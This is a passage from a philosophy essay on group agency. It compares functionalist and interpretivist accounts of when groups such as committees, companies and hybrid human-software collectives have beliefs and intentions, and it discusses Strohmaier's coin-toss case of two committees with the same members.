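- The group's behaviour results from simple rules that each individual follows, as when termites build a nest.
- The group's supposed capacities are of the same kind as its members', and its computations are no more sophisticated than theirs.

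Huebner's example of the last comes from the stock market. After the space shuttle *Challenger* blew up, traders sold shares in four companies that had helped build and launch it. Three of the share prices steadied during the day, but Morton Thiokol's kept falling. The writer James Surowiecki concluded that the market had judged Thiokol responsible. Huebner thinks the traders' own judgements fully explain the fall.

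By the same reasoning, he would probably deny that the pricing committee has a mind. Ana can easily infer "both conditions hold" from two premises, so the committee computes nothing that she couldn't. His conclusion resembles Moen's, that the group's attitudes are superfluous if the members' attitudes alone cause what the group does, but he applies it only to groups whose members do the same sort of thinking as the group.

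Rovane treats the Manhattan Project as a group agent because its scientists reasoned from a shared pool of considerations. Huebner disagrees, because he holds that the project's organisation served Robert Oppenheimer's goals. Wringe, who reviewed Huebner's *Macrocognition*, replies that someone who had to deal with the project might sensibly treat it as one agent anyway. A uranium supplier would want to know what the project needed and whether it would keep its agreements, and the answers wouldn't depend on whose goals had shaped it. Huebner thinks we are entitled to posit mental states only where they explain something we couldn't otherwise explain. Wringe points to a rival view, on which the concept of a mental state exists to help people understand and deal with one another.

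Huebner acknowledges that few actual groups fully meet his conditions. He thinks minds come in degrees, and places a honeybee colony near the bottom of the scale because its representations are tied to its immediate surroundings. Research groups in high-energy physics may come close to the top. According to Wringe, molecular biologists organise their work in ways that don't support ascribing a mind to the group.

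### Epstein's system of practical activity

Brian Epstein is also a functionalist, but he considers a wider range of states and activities. A person has beliefs, reasons from them, forms intentions, makes plans and acts, and these activities depend on one another. In *Replies to Hawley, Mikkola, and Hindriks*, Epstein (2018) calls the whole arrangement a system of practical activity and holds that a group agent is a group that realises such a system. He objects to theories that single out intention and ask what plays that role in a group. What a state does depends on the other states it works with, so one cannot identify a group's intentions without identifying the whole system.

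Much of the system that makes up a group agent may lie outside the members' heads. When Microsoft's shareholders vote, the result depends on how many shares each of them owns, not just on what they think. Even if they agreed to this weighting, the result would still depend on the shareholdings. The justices of the US Supreme Court may agree on very little, and their mental states alone would not be integrated enough to make up an agent, but rules about when the Court is in session and which cases it may hear provide some of the integration. By contrast, the people a lawyer represents in a class action probably have too little structure to be a group agent, and American law treats the law firm as the one that acts.

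Strohmaier notes another peculiarity of Epstein's theory, which is that whether a particular group is an agent depends on what kind of group it is. If faculty committees normally realise a system of practical activity, a committee that has been deadlocked since its first meeting may still count as an agent, much as a sleeping person does. An interpretivist would probably say that it isn't one, or not yet, because treating it as rational has never helped anyone predict its behaviour.

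### Tollefsen's reasons for rejecting functionalism

The first of two reasons Ritchie reports from Tollefsen's *Groups as Agents* is that people ascribe mental states without knowing about inner workings, so functionalism doesn't capture what they are doing. But people recognised water for thousands of years without knowing any chemistry. How we recognise something and what it consists in can be different questions, and functionalists are answering the second question.

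Her other reason is that functionalism is too realist about mental states to let many groups count as agents. This is an objection only if we already know that many groups are agents, and Huebner accepts the consequence. In her review of his book, Tollefsen suggests that he has to work hard to show that groups could have internal representations because of his theory of mind, not because of the idea of a group mind. Groups would be much easier to include on a theory that doesn't explain thought by internal representations. This is a fair point about the source of the difficulty, but one would still need to show that the alternative theory is a good account of individual minds.

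### Why both sides claim List and Pettit

Commentators disagree about whether List and Pettit are functionalists or interpretivists. Tollefsen reads them as functionalists, for whom the process of forming group judgements somehow realises the group's beliefs. Ritchie classes them with Huebner, and Epstein (2025), in *Social Ontology*, cites them among those who discuss group attitudes in terms of functional roles. But Strohmaier counts them as interpretivists.

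Their book supports both readings. They say they have "gestured towards a functionalist account of mind", and that beliefs and desires are what they are because of their roles in guiding action. They also cite David Lewis, who identified mental states with physical states, probably meaning states of the brain. But they adopt Dennett's intentional stance, and hold that performance should determine which attitudes we ascribe to a system, whatever it is made of.

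Strohmaier reconciles these passages by taking "functionalism" in a broad sense. A functionalist in this sense can say that a belief is whatever guides action in a certain way without saying that any particular internal state does the guiding. Dennett has called himself a functionalist in this sense while remaining an interpretivist. On this reading, List and Pettit's long discussions of voting rules and other inner workings explain how a group manages to behave like an agent, not what it is for a group to have beliefs. This seems the better reading, though the references to Lewis fit it awkwardly.

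### Too many agents

If only outward behaviour counts, interpretivists may have to recognise agents where there are none. Christopher Peacocke gave a well-known example in 1983, as an objection to Dennett. He imagined a human body with no brain, whose nerves are controlled by radio from a computer on Mars so that it walks about and talks like anyone else. Using the intentional stance, we can predict this body's behaviour as reliably as an ordinary person's, but Peacocke regards it as a puppet. A functionalist can deny that the body is an agent because functionalists also consider what is inside it, and its skull is empty.

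How damaging the example is depends on how the computer works, though. If it goes through states that play the roles of beliefs and desires, a functionalist should presumably say that there is an agent whose thinking happens on Mars. The example is more damaging if the computer merely looks up each response in an enormous stored list, as in a related case of Block's, because the behaviour then makes sense even though nothing on either planet plays the role of a belief.

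Bruno Mölder, another defender of interpretivism, concedes that predictive success isn't enough. He replies that our everyday practice of ascribing attitudes limits what we may ascribe them to. It allows us to ascribe them to people, but not to tables, lecterns or bodies with empty heads. This may deal with the marionette, but Strohmaier points out that it's little help with groups, where the doubtful cases are quite ordinary.

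His example is the human race. One can roughly predict much of what humanity does, such as burning coal, clearing forests and building airports, by ascribing to it an intention to warm the planet. But humanity isn't an agent, and it certainly doesn't intend global warming.

List and Pettit can exclude the case by their standards of rationality, because humanity also closes coal plants, which makes no sense if it is trying to warm the planet. Interpretivists can add a test like the one Dennett named after Sherlock Holmes. If somebody invented an energy source that was cheaper than coal and produced no greenhouse gases, an agent that wanted warming would refuse to use it. Most people would switch, so the ascription of that aim fails the test.

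Tollefsen adds Davidson's requirement that an agent must say things others can interpret. Individual people and governments talk about the climate, but nobody speaks for the human race as a spokeswoman speaks for Ford. In her review of Huebner, Tollefsen argues more generally that a single successful prediction isn't yet interpretation, any more than swinging a club is playing golf. She says interpreting others includes telling connected stories about them and holding them responsible. She suspects that a close look at, say, investigations into a group's legal guilt would show that interpretation fails wherever the group has no unified perspective. One could check this in the records of such investigations.

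Together these restrictions exclude most of the unwanted agents. They also make a counterexample harder to produce, because it must now involve an ordinary group that behaves rationally and speaks intelligibly. Strohmaier designed his counterexample to meet those conditions.

### Where does a group's outward behaviour begin?

In people, the skull roughly separates behaviour from internal processes, so raising an arm counts as behaviour but the firing of a neuron doesn't. Without some such boundary, Dennett's view would be hard to tell apart from Fodor's, on which having a belief requires a matching structure in the brain. Neither Tollefsen nor List and Pettit say what should serve as this boundary for groups.

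If everything that members do is internal to the group, then the library team that reshelves books never does anything, because its members do all the shelving. At the other extreme, one could count everything members do as the group's outward behaviour, including what they say to one another in private meetings. Strohmaier thinks this would leave no interesting difference between interpretivism and functionalism, because functionalists too will look for a group's beliefs in what its members say and do.

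He therefore proposes that something a member does is outward behaviour of the group if and only if it engages with something outside the group. When a member of the library team shelves a book, the team behaves outwardly, since the book isn't part of the team. When two members discuss where the book should go, they engage only with each other, so their discussion is an inner working.

The test needs some refinement, because people in a meeting warm the room and move the air, and Strohmaier doesn't want these effects to make their discussion count as outward behaviour. He leaves the details to interpretivists, and says that if no principled boundary exists, functionalism wins. That conclusion seems too quick, since functionalists, on his definition, require *internal* states and so need a boundary as well. And if Epstein is right, some of what makes the Supreme Court an agent isn't inside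 it in any obvious sense.

### Two committees with the same members

A philosophy department fills its committees by drawing names from an urn. It draws five names for the teaching committee, puts them back, and happens to draw the same five for the public engagement committee. In a department of twenty, the odds against this are about 15,500 to one, but the argument doesn't depend on the match happening by chance. The boards of two Massachusetts transport bodies were set up to have the same members, and one of them is the board that needed a gavel before it could set fares.

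Suppose the teaching committee decides to send round a text about teaching methods, and its members send it. The public engagement committee has exactly the same members, so by Strohmaier's test the sending is outward behaviour of both committees. But only the teaching committee intended it. If outward behaviour settles what a group intends, how can two groups that behaved in the same way differ in what they intended?

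Both committees sent the text, but at this stage it is easy to tell from the email itself whose intention it carried out, because it bears the teaching committee's signature or came from its account.

Strohmaier then considers cases without a signature. In one, the public engagement committee decides to invite everybody to the pub, and an unsigned invitation goes out from an account that belongs to neither committee. In another, the teaching committee decides to hide alarm clocks around the department, to go off during lectures. Anyone outside the two committees could observe only five people buying clocks and putting them in corners. The members know at which meeting they made the decision, but what they said there doesn't count as outward behaviour.

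Interpretivists can answer this too, because they don't rely only on what an agent actually does. Tollefsen describes attitudes as dispositions, and the two committees have different ones. If the head of department threatened to dismiss everybody involved, the teaching committee would confess to the clocks and the public engagement committee would deny any involvement. An idealised interpreter could take this into account even if nobody ever asks.

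Strohmaier accepts that interpretivists can appeal to dispositions, but only to those that could really show themselves. He cites Mölder, who says the relevant patterns must be "apt to appear or become manifest to interpreters". Otherwise, he argues, interpretivists would be reading dispositions off the group's inner workings and calling them behaviour.

### The coin toss

The final case is designed so that no disposition can settle what each committee intends. Each committee can dissolve itself or the other simply by forming the intention to do so. At a joint session, a member announces that each committee hereby intends to end its own tenure, and both cease to exist at once. It would look the same from outside if each had dissolved the other, or if one had dissolved both, and neither committee still exists to clarify what happened.

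An interpretivist could still reply that if somebody had interrupted the announcement to ask what was coming, the committees would have explained. Strohmaier therefore has the member announce that the committees' intentions will depend on a coin toss, and then toss the coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| The teaching committee intends to end | itself | the public engagement committee |
| The public engagement committee intends to end | itself | the teaching committee |
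| Result | Both committees end | Both committees end |

The coin lands heads. Before it landed, the committees were not disposed to give one answer rather than the other, and afterwards there are no committees to ask. But the five people in the room know that each committee intended to end itself. If they are right, two groups differed in what they intended without differing in anything they did or could have shown.

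One might object that the coin belongs to neither committee, so the toss is outward behaviour by Strohmaier's own test. But seeing it land heads wouldn't help an outsider who hadn't heard the announcement. Strohmaier also remarks that the members could choose at random in their heads, without a coin.

### Four replies and his answers

Interpretivists might first deny that there are two committees, and say that a single group of five people intended both tenures to end. Strohmaier answers that most philosophers who write about groups now accept that two groups can have the same members. The teaching committee has duties that the public engagement committee lacks, and one thing can't both have a duty and lack it.

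Pagano (2023), in *Functionalism, Pluralities, and Groups*, argues that two common arguments against identifying a group with its members are unsound. One is that a group's members can change, and the other is that several groups can have the same members. This doesn't show that the teaching committee and the public engagement committee are one committee, but it means that interpretivists who want to identify groups with their members can't be dismissed just by pointing to groups that share all their members. They would still need to explain how the same five people can have different duties as one committee and as the other, and whether they can have different intentions in the same way.

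The second reply is that there is no fact about which committee intended what. Dennett allows for such indeterminacy when two interpretations fit equally well. Strohmaier objects that the members would all give the same account of the meeting. They heard the announcement and saw the coin, and nothing about the decision seems indeterminate to them.

An interpretivist might say that the members know only which words somebody spoke and how a coin fell, and that these facts make no difference to what the committees intend unless they could affect what the committees do. That is consistent but would be hard to maintain in practice. Suppose the university allows committees to dissolve themselves but not one another. The dean will want to know whether either committee broke the rule, so she will ask the five members. Since they all agree on the answer, it would be strange to tell her that there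 isn't one.

Third, interpretivists could argue that the committees had no intentions because they fail to meet one of the restrictions on agency. Strohmaier sees no reason to think so. They are ordinary committees that have nothing in common with brainless puppets, they act rationally, and they can have spoken intelligibly on many earlier occasions. They never comment on their final intentions, but people don't comment on all of theirs either. A restriction strict enough to exclude these committees would leave interpretivists with very few group agents.

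The remaining reply is that discussion among the members should count as part of the group's behaviour, so that an interpreter who hears the announcement can ascribe the right intentions. Strohmaier answers that this gives up what made interpretivism interesting. Tollefsen herself had argued that one can predict Ford's prices without attending to what the president says to other managers. And nobody would let an interpretivist about persons solve a difficult case by counting the firing of neurons as part of the person's behaviour.

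### Self-representation

Functionalists can look inside the committees, but they still have to explain why what they find there is one committee's intention rather than the other's. Strohmaier rejects the easy answer that a group intends whatever its members are aware of having decided on its behalf, because the same definition of intention should apply to individual people, who don't have members.

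Strohmaier suggests instead that an agent's intention must have a certain causal connection to the agent's representation of itself. Both would be states of the brain in a person, while in the committees they would depend on how the members think about what they are doing. The five people represent the teaching committee and the public engagement committee separately, and each of the two intentions has the right connection to only one of these representations. Strohmaier offers this as one possibility among many and admits that it would look ad hoc without independent support.

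The functionalist must also explain what makes one of the two representations the teaching committee's representation of itself, rather than the public engagement committee's representation of a neighbouring committee, since both are in the same five heads. The natural answer is that the members have relied on it whenever they acted as the teaching committee, for example when they signed emails or answered to the dean. But interpretivists can use that history too. The functionalist's advantage is only that she can also use what happened in the last few seconds, when the members connected one intention with each committee and nobody outside could have known.

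### What the case defeats

An interpretivist who relies on behaviour alone can still appeal to what the committees were disposed to say. If the dissolution had taken effect a minute later and the dean had telephoned, the committees would have told her that each had meant to end itself. After tails, they would have told her something else. Their dispositions therefore differed, although they ceased to exist before they could say anything. Strohmaier excludes dispositions that can't be manifested, but people accept them in other cases. If a woman decides to leave her house to her sister and dies at that instant, she has still made a decision, and part of what we mean is that she would have told her lawyer had she lived. But the only reason to believe the committees had such dispositions is what happened in the meeting. An interpreter would have to know about the meeting to ascribe them, which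 is close to admitting that inner workings count.

It seems better to admit evidence about a group's inner workings openly. Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, defends an "internalist" interpretivism. Other interpretivists treat a group as a black box, disregarding its inner workings as they disregard a person's brain. Corver argues that one can interpret a group accurately only by looking inside it, and that the primary evidence for its attitudes should be what the members involved in its internal processes believe and intend. Brouwer and colleagues also let their idealised interpreter know facts about a group's inner workings. With that evidence, an interpreter can easily tell the two committees apart.

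Strohmaier would say that such a theory is no longer interestingly different from functionalism. But he compares members to neurons, and interpretivists set neurons aside because a neuron's firing can't be understood as a reason for anything. What people say in a meeting consists largely of reasons. Someone interpreting a person would gladly read that person's diary or listen to her muttering to herself, even if she meant nobody else to hear. A committee's private discussion seems more like a diary than like a brain scan. Interpretivists have relied on such evidence themselves. Tollefsen's example of the tobacco company, for instance, depends on the company's internal documents.

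Even when the two theories allow the same evidence about a group's inner workings, they can also disagree about what that evidence has to show. Suppose that no forecast or directive at Ford includes the claim that customers care about fuel costs, but the designers, dealers and buyers all work as if customers do, each out of a separate habit. An interpretivist can ascribe the belief to Ford because it makes sense of the whole pattern. Huebner would look for representations that the company's units combine, and might find none. The disagreement could go the other way over the permanently deadlocked committee, which Epstein could count as an agent when the interpretivist would not.

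The coin toss refutes, or nearly refutes, the view that a group's outward performance alone fixes its attitudes. This is a serious problem for List and Pettit, who explicitly say that performance should dictate which attitudes we ascribe to a group. The coin toss doesn't refute the view that a group has whatever attitudes the best interpretation of all the facts would give it.

The case doesn't show that Corver is right to put members' attitudes first. The committees' outward behaviour fits two interpretations equally well, and an interpreter can use the meeting to choose between them. An interpreter could therefore give priority to what a group does and consult its discussions only when its conduct leaves a question open. The two policies give different results when words and conduct conflict. The pricing committee's members might all sincerely agree in a meeting that costs will rise, while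 the company spends the next year budgeting for level costs and turning down every contract that would protect it against a rise. An interpreter who starts from the members' attitudes will say that the company believes costs will rise and keeps failing to act on that belief, while one who starts from the company's conduct will say that it never came to believe this.

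## What must an interpreter know about a group that is partly made of machines?

Suppose a program replaces the pricing committee. Every night it reads suppliers' price lists and adjusts the company's prices. An interpreter who starts from the members' beliefs then has little to work with, because nobody in the company has an opinion about tomorrow's prices. Brouwer and colleagues designed their version of interpretivism for cases like this. They call a group with both human and artificial components a hybrid collective, and let the artificial components contribute to its beliefs and actions on the same terms as the human ones. They draw their idea of the interpreter from David Lewis and, more recently, Robbie Williams, and she knows much more than Dennett's or Tollefsen's interpreter.

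### An interpreter who knows all the physics

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we want to know what a man called Karl believes, what he desires, and what he means by his words. At the start we know nothing about Karl's mind, but we know every physical fact about him, including how he moves, what light and sound he absorbs, the mass and charge of each of his particles, his whole physical history, and what causes what inside him.

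Lewis asks how the physical facts make it true that Karl thinks one thing rather than another, not how anybody could find out what Karl thinks. The "mighty knower" who works out the answer is only a way of dramatising that question, so the theory doesn't need actual interpreters. Brouwer and colleagues say that for Dennett and Tollefsen, by contrast, it matters that there really are interpreters with an established practice. That seems a little unfair to Dennett, whose patterns are real whether or not anybody has spotted them. The difference from Tollefsen is clearer. Her practice-based account doesn't exclude machines, as Brouwer and colleagues point out, but it doesn't explain what they contribute either.

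Two of Lewis's constraints on the interpreter matter most here. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis puts this in terms of decision theory. In a simple version, the value of an option *a* to Karl is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*),

where P(*s*) is how strongly he believes that the world is in state *s*, U(*a*, *s*) is how much he wants what *a* would then lead to, and the sum runs over all the possible states. The interpreter should choose P and U so that no alternative open to Karl had a higher value than what he actually did.

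This constraint allows many interpretations of the same behaviour. Suppose Karl takes an umbrella. Carrying it has a value of −1 to him whatever the weather, and getting wet would have a value of −5. Taking the umbrella is then rational if he thinks the chance of rain is at least 20%. If getting wet would have a value of only −2, he must think the chance is at least 50%. His behaviour fits either interpretation, and it also fits some very strange ones. Williams told the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2015) about arguments that "wild and crazy" interpretations can rationalise an agent's actions as well as sensible ones do. Pautz (2021), discussing Williams's theory, gives the example of a prehistoric woman who sees a tomato and picks it. We could explain this by saying that she takes it for a lump of mud and wants to eat mud.

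Lewis's other constraint, his version of the principle of charity, rules out the mud. The interpreter should take Karl to believe and desire what he ought to, given the life he has led, including any mistakes we would have made in his place. Williams combines the two constraints by counting responsiveness to reasons as part of being rational. On his view, the correct interpretation is the one that makes the subject most rational, other things being equal. Other things are not always equal, because the interpreter could often make Karl look more rational by giving him bizarre concepts or desires, and a simpler theory on which he sometimes blunders may be better. If the best interpretations tie, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate, as they are for Dennett.

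### Cereal and rain

The interpreter has to know what Karl's evidence is and which of his movements are actions before she can say that he responded rationally. Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, explains these first, in terms of functions. A thermostat may contain a metal strip that bends as the room warms up. Each shape of the strip represents a temperature because the strip's function is to take that shape at that temperature. Williams thinks perception works in roughly the same way, and he gives a parallel account of intentions to move. Beliefs need a different treatment because they can be false even when nothing in the believer has malfunctioned. Someone can believe on good evidence that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow, and the wall can still fall down. Williams therefore uses interpretation only for the states that come between perception and intention.

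Humans have much the same senses and muscles, so an interpreter of humans can know in advance what to count as evidence and action. Groups differ from one another much more. Brouwer and colleagues show that defining a group's evidence as whatever its members believe includes both too much and too little.

In their example of including too much in a group's evidence, Karl buys aeroplanes for an airline and has extensive opinions about brands of breakfast cereal. The airline's evidence includes the opinions of Janine, the head of in-flight catering, but not Karl's, because the airline has no mechanism through which his opinions would affect the breakfasts it serves.

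The rule includes too little because some of a group's information isn't in anybody's head. Suppose Uber installs sensors that signal when it rains, so that it can raise its fares before demand goes up. A sensor has no desires and makes no choices, so it's hard to call it an agent with beliefs, but Uber still has the information. If everyone in the company missed a signal, Brouwer and colleagues would say that Uber had the evidence and failed to act on it. This seems right if the sensor normally feeds into the fares and the connection failed on that occasion, but it is less convincing if nobody ever connected the sensor to anything.

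An interpreter must also work out which actions are the group's. Starbucks may buy a new type of coffee machine because one manager with the authority to do so signs an order. It may develop a new drink through the work of one team, or vote as a whole to become a workers' cooperative. The same people also act on their own behalf, so the interpreter can't identify what Starbucks did just by checking who acted. Some of a group's actions are carried out by machines alone. If a passenger sets off a metal detector and an automatic door closes in front of him, airport security has stopped him, although the door has no mind and no guard has noticed him yet.

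Brouwer and colleagues prefer to treat both the camera and the guards as contributing directly to what airport security knows. They don't object to saying, where it fits, that the detector extends a guard's mind, much as a notebook might extend somebody's memory. But a camera that recognises dangerous objects and raises the alarm may be doing a job that a second guard used to do, and nobody would have described that guard as an extension of the first.

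### Choosing a structure

The interpreter of a group must therefore first work out its structure. A structure here is a rule for which physical states in and around the group count as its evidence and which count as its intentions. She starts with a rough picture that includes everything causally connected with the group, then compares candidate structures. For each, she lists the evidence and actions it yields and looks for the beliefs and desires that make best sense of them. The correct structure is the one that lets her interpret the group as most rational, again other things being equal.

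Here is how the comparison might go at the airport, when the door has closed and two guards have come running to search the passenger:

| Candidate structure | What the interpreter has to explain | How well she can explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The guards only | Two guards run to a door that has just closed | The guards' conduct makes sense, but the door is merely something that happened to them |
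| The guards, the detector and the door | A warning, a closed door and a search | Airport security suspects that the passenger is armed and wants to keep him away from the planes |
| Everybody and everything in the terminal | All of that, plus people buying perfume and running for flights | No single set of aims fits |

The second structure does best. Brouwer and colleagues likewise treat airport security as an agent but not the airport as a whole.

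The interpreter works out what the group believes and what the evidence was at the same time, so using each to help settle the other is not circular. Similarly, a codebreaker with a stained page decides which marks are letters and which are smudges by seeing which choice lets her read the message.

A bigger worry is that the interpreter may have too much freedom. She could make almost any group look rational by leaving embarrassing conduct out of the list of its actions. When a bonus scheme leads the branch managers to sell to customers who will never pay, the company looks more sensible if those sales are the managers' own doing. Perhaps they are, if the managers broke company rules. But the interpreter could use the same move to excuse any bad decision a company makes.

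The words "other things being equal" have to prevent this. A structure that counts a sale as the company's whenever a manager makes it within her authority is simple, and it includes her mistakes. One with an exception for each bad sale would be longer and explain less. This answer is reasonable and resembles Dennett's point about noisy patterns, but Brouwer and colleagues don't say how much rationality the interpreter should give up for simplicity.

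Charity also helps less with groups than with people. Lewis thought there were limits to what a person could intelligibly want for its own sake, and that a saucer of mud fell outside them. But people can set up a company to sell mud, so an interpreter of companies can rule out far fewer desires in advance and has to rely more on their charters and on what they do.

### The lawyer and the billing system

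Karl's carrying an umbrella helps to show that he believes it will rain, but the belief itself is presumably a state of his brain, and it is one of the causes of his carrying the umbrella. Brouwer and colleagues therefore distinguish the facts that fix an agent's attitudes from the facts that ground them. The fixing facts are about evidence and action, and an interpreter can use them to work out what the agent believes and desires. The grounding facts are about the physical states that constitute those beliefs and desires. Tollefsen doesn't make this distinction when she treats Ford's beliefs as dispositions.

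List and Pettit claim that a group's attitudes supervene on its members' contributions. This raises two questions, and Brouwer and colleagues think the members' attitudes are not enough to answer either.

Their example of fixing is a company that keeps an outside lawyer on retainer. When somebody sues, she uses her own judgement to decide how the company will respond. Her decisions count as the company's, so an interpretation of the company has to make sense of them. But she isn't a member, and there may be no member who understands the position she has taken. Even if the members contributed by hiring her, that doesn't settle what she will decide, since two companies with exactly similar members could take opposite positions in court because their lawyers disagreed.

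For grounding, they describe an electricity company that deals with its customers mainly through an automated system, which records how much electricity each customer uses and how much she owes. Suppose one customer owes 84 pounds. The company sends her a bill for that amount, then a reminder, and stops when she pays. The best interpretation of the company will include a belief that she owed 84 pounds, although no employee ever looked at her account. An interpreter who considered only the employees would have nothing to identify with this belief, but one who knows all the physical facts can identify it with a state of the automated system.

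This raises the question of whether the lawyer is part of the company. Brouwer and colleagues mention two possible answers. We could count everything in the company's structure as part of the company, or we could leave membership to convention and accept that a group's thinking may extend beyond its members. The second answer seems better, since a transport authority can surely decide whether the official with the gavel sits on its board. The interpreter also doesn't need a boundary to tell apart two committees with the same members, since she may use facts from inside or outside the group.

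### Starbucks without its staff

This method doesn't require any of a group's components to be human. Brouwer and colleagues test the idea with a story about Starbucks. At first, Starbucks believes that the time is right to open in Namibia because the head of its Europe, Middle East and Africa division believes it. Starbucks then develops planning software that selects the best places for new shops, and adopts a policy of always following its recommendations. These happen to match the managers' earlier verdicts, so Starbucks still believes that it should open in Namibia, but now because of the software's recommendation. It keeps replacing people with programs, robotic arms and self-driving vehicles, while maintaining the same overall functional profile, until no humans are left. Brouwer and colleagues see no reason to stop ascribing attitudes to Starbucks at any point.

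The argument depends on keeping the functional profile the same, as well as the outward behaviour. Suppose the last step replaced everything with a giant table of stored responses, like the list in Block's example. Williams denies that a robot run by such a table has beliefs, and an interpreter who knew the physics would have to take the table into account.

Even if Starbucks is still an agent at the end of the story, it may not be a group agent, since we might have turned it into one complicated robot. Brouwer and colleagues therefore suggest a test for what they call a collective agent, which is a group agent whose members need not be human. Its agency has to arise from a system of interacting elements, at least some of which are agents themselves, and their agency must help to explain the agency of the whole. A robot powered by a hamster in a wheel contains an agent but fails the test,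 because what the hamster wants doesn't explain where the robot goes.

Under this test, Starbucks becomes a robot if a single program ends up controlling every coffee machine and delivery van. But suppose one program looks for busy streets, another tries to buy beans cheaply, and the two bargain over the budget. If each responds sensibly to its own information in light of its own aims, Starbucks is still a collective agent. The second case only has to be possible for Brouwer and colleagues to show that human involvement isn't essential, whether or not groups of present-day AI agents meet the test.

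How many things count as collective agents depends on what counts as an agent. Brouwer and colleagues require only that an agent respond more or less rationally to its evidence in the light of its aims. It need not be conscious, free or aware of itself. By this standard, even an individual person might be a collective agent. If some of the subsystems in Huebner's picture of the mind have crude aims and information of their own, their agency may help to explain the person's. Anyone who finds this absurd will want a stricter definition of an agent, which fewer of the programs at Starbucks will meet.

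The story also assumes that the company at the end is the same one that had human managers at the beginning. To explain how a group survives such changes, Brouwer and colleagues borrow a theory of changing objects from the philosopher Kit Fine. At any one time, a bowling team consists of certain people in certain roles, such as captain and player. It is the same team over time because of a principle that picks out the right people and roles at each moment. When Carl replaces Charles, the team continues under one possible principle and ends under another. Fine doesn't explain how to choose between them. Brouwer and colleagues let the interpreter choose the principle that makes the team's whole history most rational. If the team keeps playing its matches and adding Carl's points to Charles's, it has survived.

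In the same way, if the software honours the leases that the managers signed and carries on with their plan for Namibia, the history makes most sense as one company's. But Brouwer and colleagues accept that such continuity can't settle every case. A competitor that bought the leases and the plans might continue them just as faithfully, and we would probably rely on the law to determine whether it was the same company.

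### Too many structures

Even a small group has a huge number of candidate structures. Suppose the interpreter asks only whether each component supplies evidence, carries out actions, does both or does neither. A group with 10 components then has 4¹⁰ candidate structures, or about a million. A group with 50 has about 10³⁰, and the interpreter would still have to find the best beliefs and desires for each structure.

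This means that nobody could apply the theory to a real company by following it literally, but it doesn't show that the theory is false. Lewis says his mighty knower won't mind trying every possible solution, since the theory is about what determines Karl's attitudes, not how to discover them. *Sociomaterial Agency Beyond Group Agency* (Ferrario 2017), an earlier sketch of the approach, proposed making the approach usable by drawing on the theory of judgment aggregation, which studies rules like those the pricing committee might adopt. That could reduce the search to a manageable list of rules, at least for groups whose components deliver something like verdicts.

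Even with unlimited computing power, an interpreter would face another difficulty in choosing between structures. Suppose that on one structure a company performed 40 actions, all of which make sense, while on another it performed 100, of which 95 make sense. The first makes the company more consistently rational, but the second explains more of what happened. Brouwer and colleagues assume that such structures can be compared, but acknowledge that this is hard to argue for decisively without working out the interpreter's choice in more formal detail. Until somebody does that, the theory identifies considerations that favour a structure but doesn't always determine which structure is best.

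With people, it helps to look at others of the same kind. In Lewis (1983), *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, the correct interpretation of Karl, the person being interpreted, is the one given by the best scheme for Karl's kind, even if it suits Karl badly. Lewis compares him to a faulty pocket calculator. If a hardware state means that a particular number is stored in register 17 in other calculators of the same model, it means the same in the faulty one, even though it no longer has its usual effects. An interpreter could treat a fault in a widely used billing system in the same way. But Lewis adds that if humans differed enough in their hardware, Karl's kind might contain only Karl and the ways he might have been. Many companies are probably closer to this situation than people are. Brouwer and colleagues think that limited generalisations are possible about courts or research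 teams, but an interpreter of an unusual company will have less evidence and should expect more ties between interpretations.

### How much interpretivism is left?

Brouwer and colleagues describe their theory as both functionalist and interpretivist, an overlap that is hard to avoid because they draw on Lewis. Elliott (2023) argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis was a functionalist, and that it is a myth that he was an interpretivist of the usual sort. The causal roles that mattered to Lewis were those an inner state typically plays in creatures of a given kind. On Elliott's reading, the principles of interpretation were just a stylised way of describing those roles, and Lewis himself later called his 1974 paper "too behaviouristic".

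Interpretivists and functionalists explain group agency in a different order, even though someone who agrees with Strohmaier will conclude that interpretivists can handle machines and coin tosses only by becoming functionalists. Huebner starts with the units and their representations and works upwards. Brouwer and colleagues start with the group, ask what it would have to believe and want for its conduct to make sense, and then look for states that could be those beliefs and desires. On their account, Uber's sensor reports rain to the company because the best interpretation of Uber requires this, whether or not the sensor represents anything on its own. In most cases, though, both methods would probably arrive at the same beliefs.

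On Pautz's reading, Williams excludes the robot with the giant table by requiring a separate inner state for each of an agent's core beliefs. Pautz objects by imagining a twin of yours who has the same experiences and dispositions, but whose brain network doesn't divide into separate states. If you switched between the two kinds of brain every hour, you wouldn't notice. Yet the requirement implies that your beliefs would keep vanishing and returning, which is hard to accept.

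Similarly, the electricity company might replace its database with a trained network that gives the right balance for every customer, although no part of the network stores any one balance. The company would send the same bills and reminders as before, so it would be odd to say that it no longer believed anybody owed it money. The comparison isn't perfect, because Pautz's example gets some of its force from the experiences you and your twin share, and a company presumably has none.

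Brouwer and colleagues can avoid the problem because they leave open whether beliefs belong to separate states or to the agent as a whole. Elliott notes that Lewis often took the entire system of beliefs and desires as his basic unit. If the company's beliefs are jointly grounded in the total state of its network, software and staff, it keeps them when it changes its technology. But the interpreter can no longer point to the part of the system that constitutes the belief about the 84 pounds, as she could when the company had a database.

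## Can the interpretive criterion be turned into a measurement?

Brouwer and colleagues leave open how to score one interpretation of a group against another. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond propose a way to do this in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026). They ascribe agency to a group when one can predict what it does by treating its members' joint actions as rational and goal-directed. The idea is similar to Dennett's, but they state it mathematically, so an investigator can in principle calculate how far a group falls short of this criterion.

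### Systems that would have acted differently

Their notion of an agent builds on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A rock can block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. Someone who recorded only what the rock and the firm actually did might credit both with aims. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues criticise definitions that count a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described briefly in terms of aims. Dennett's real patterns avoid this criticism only if they cover what a system would do in other circumstances as well as what it actually does.

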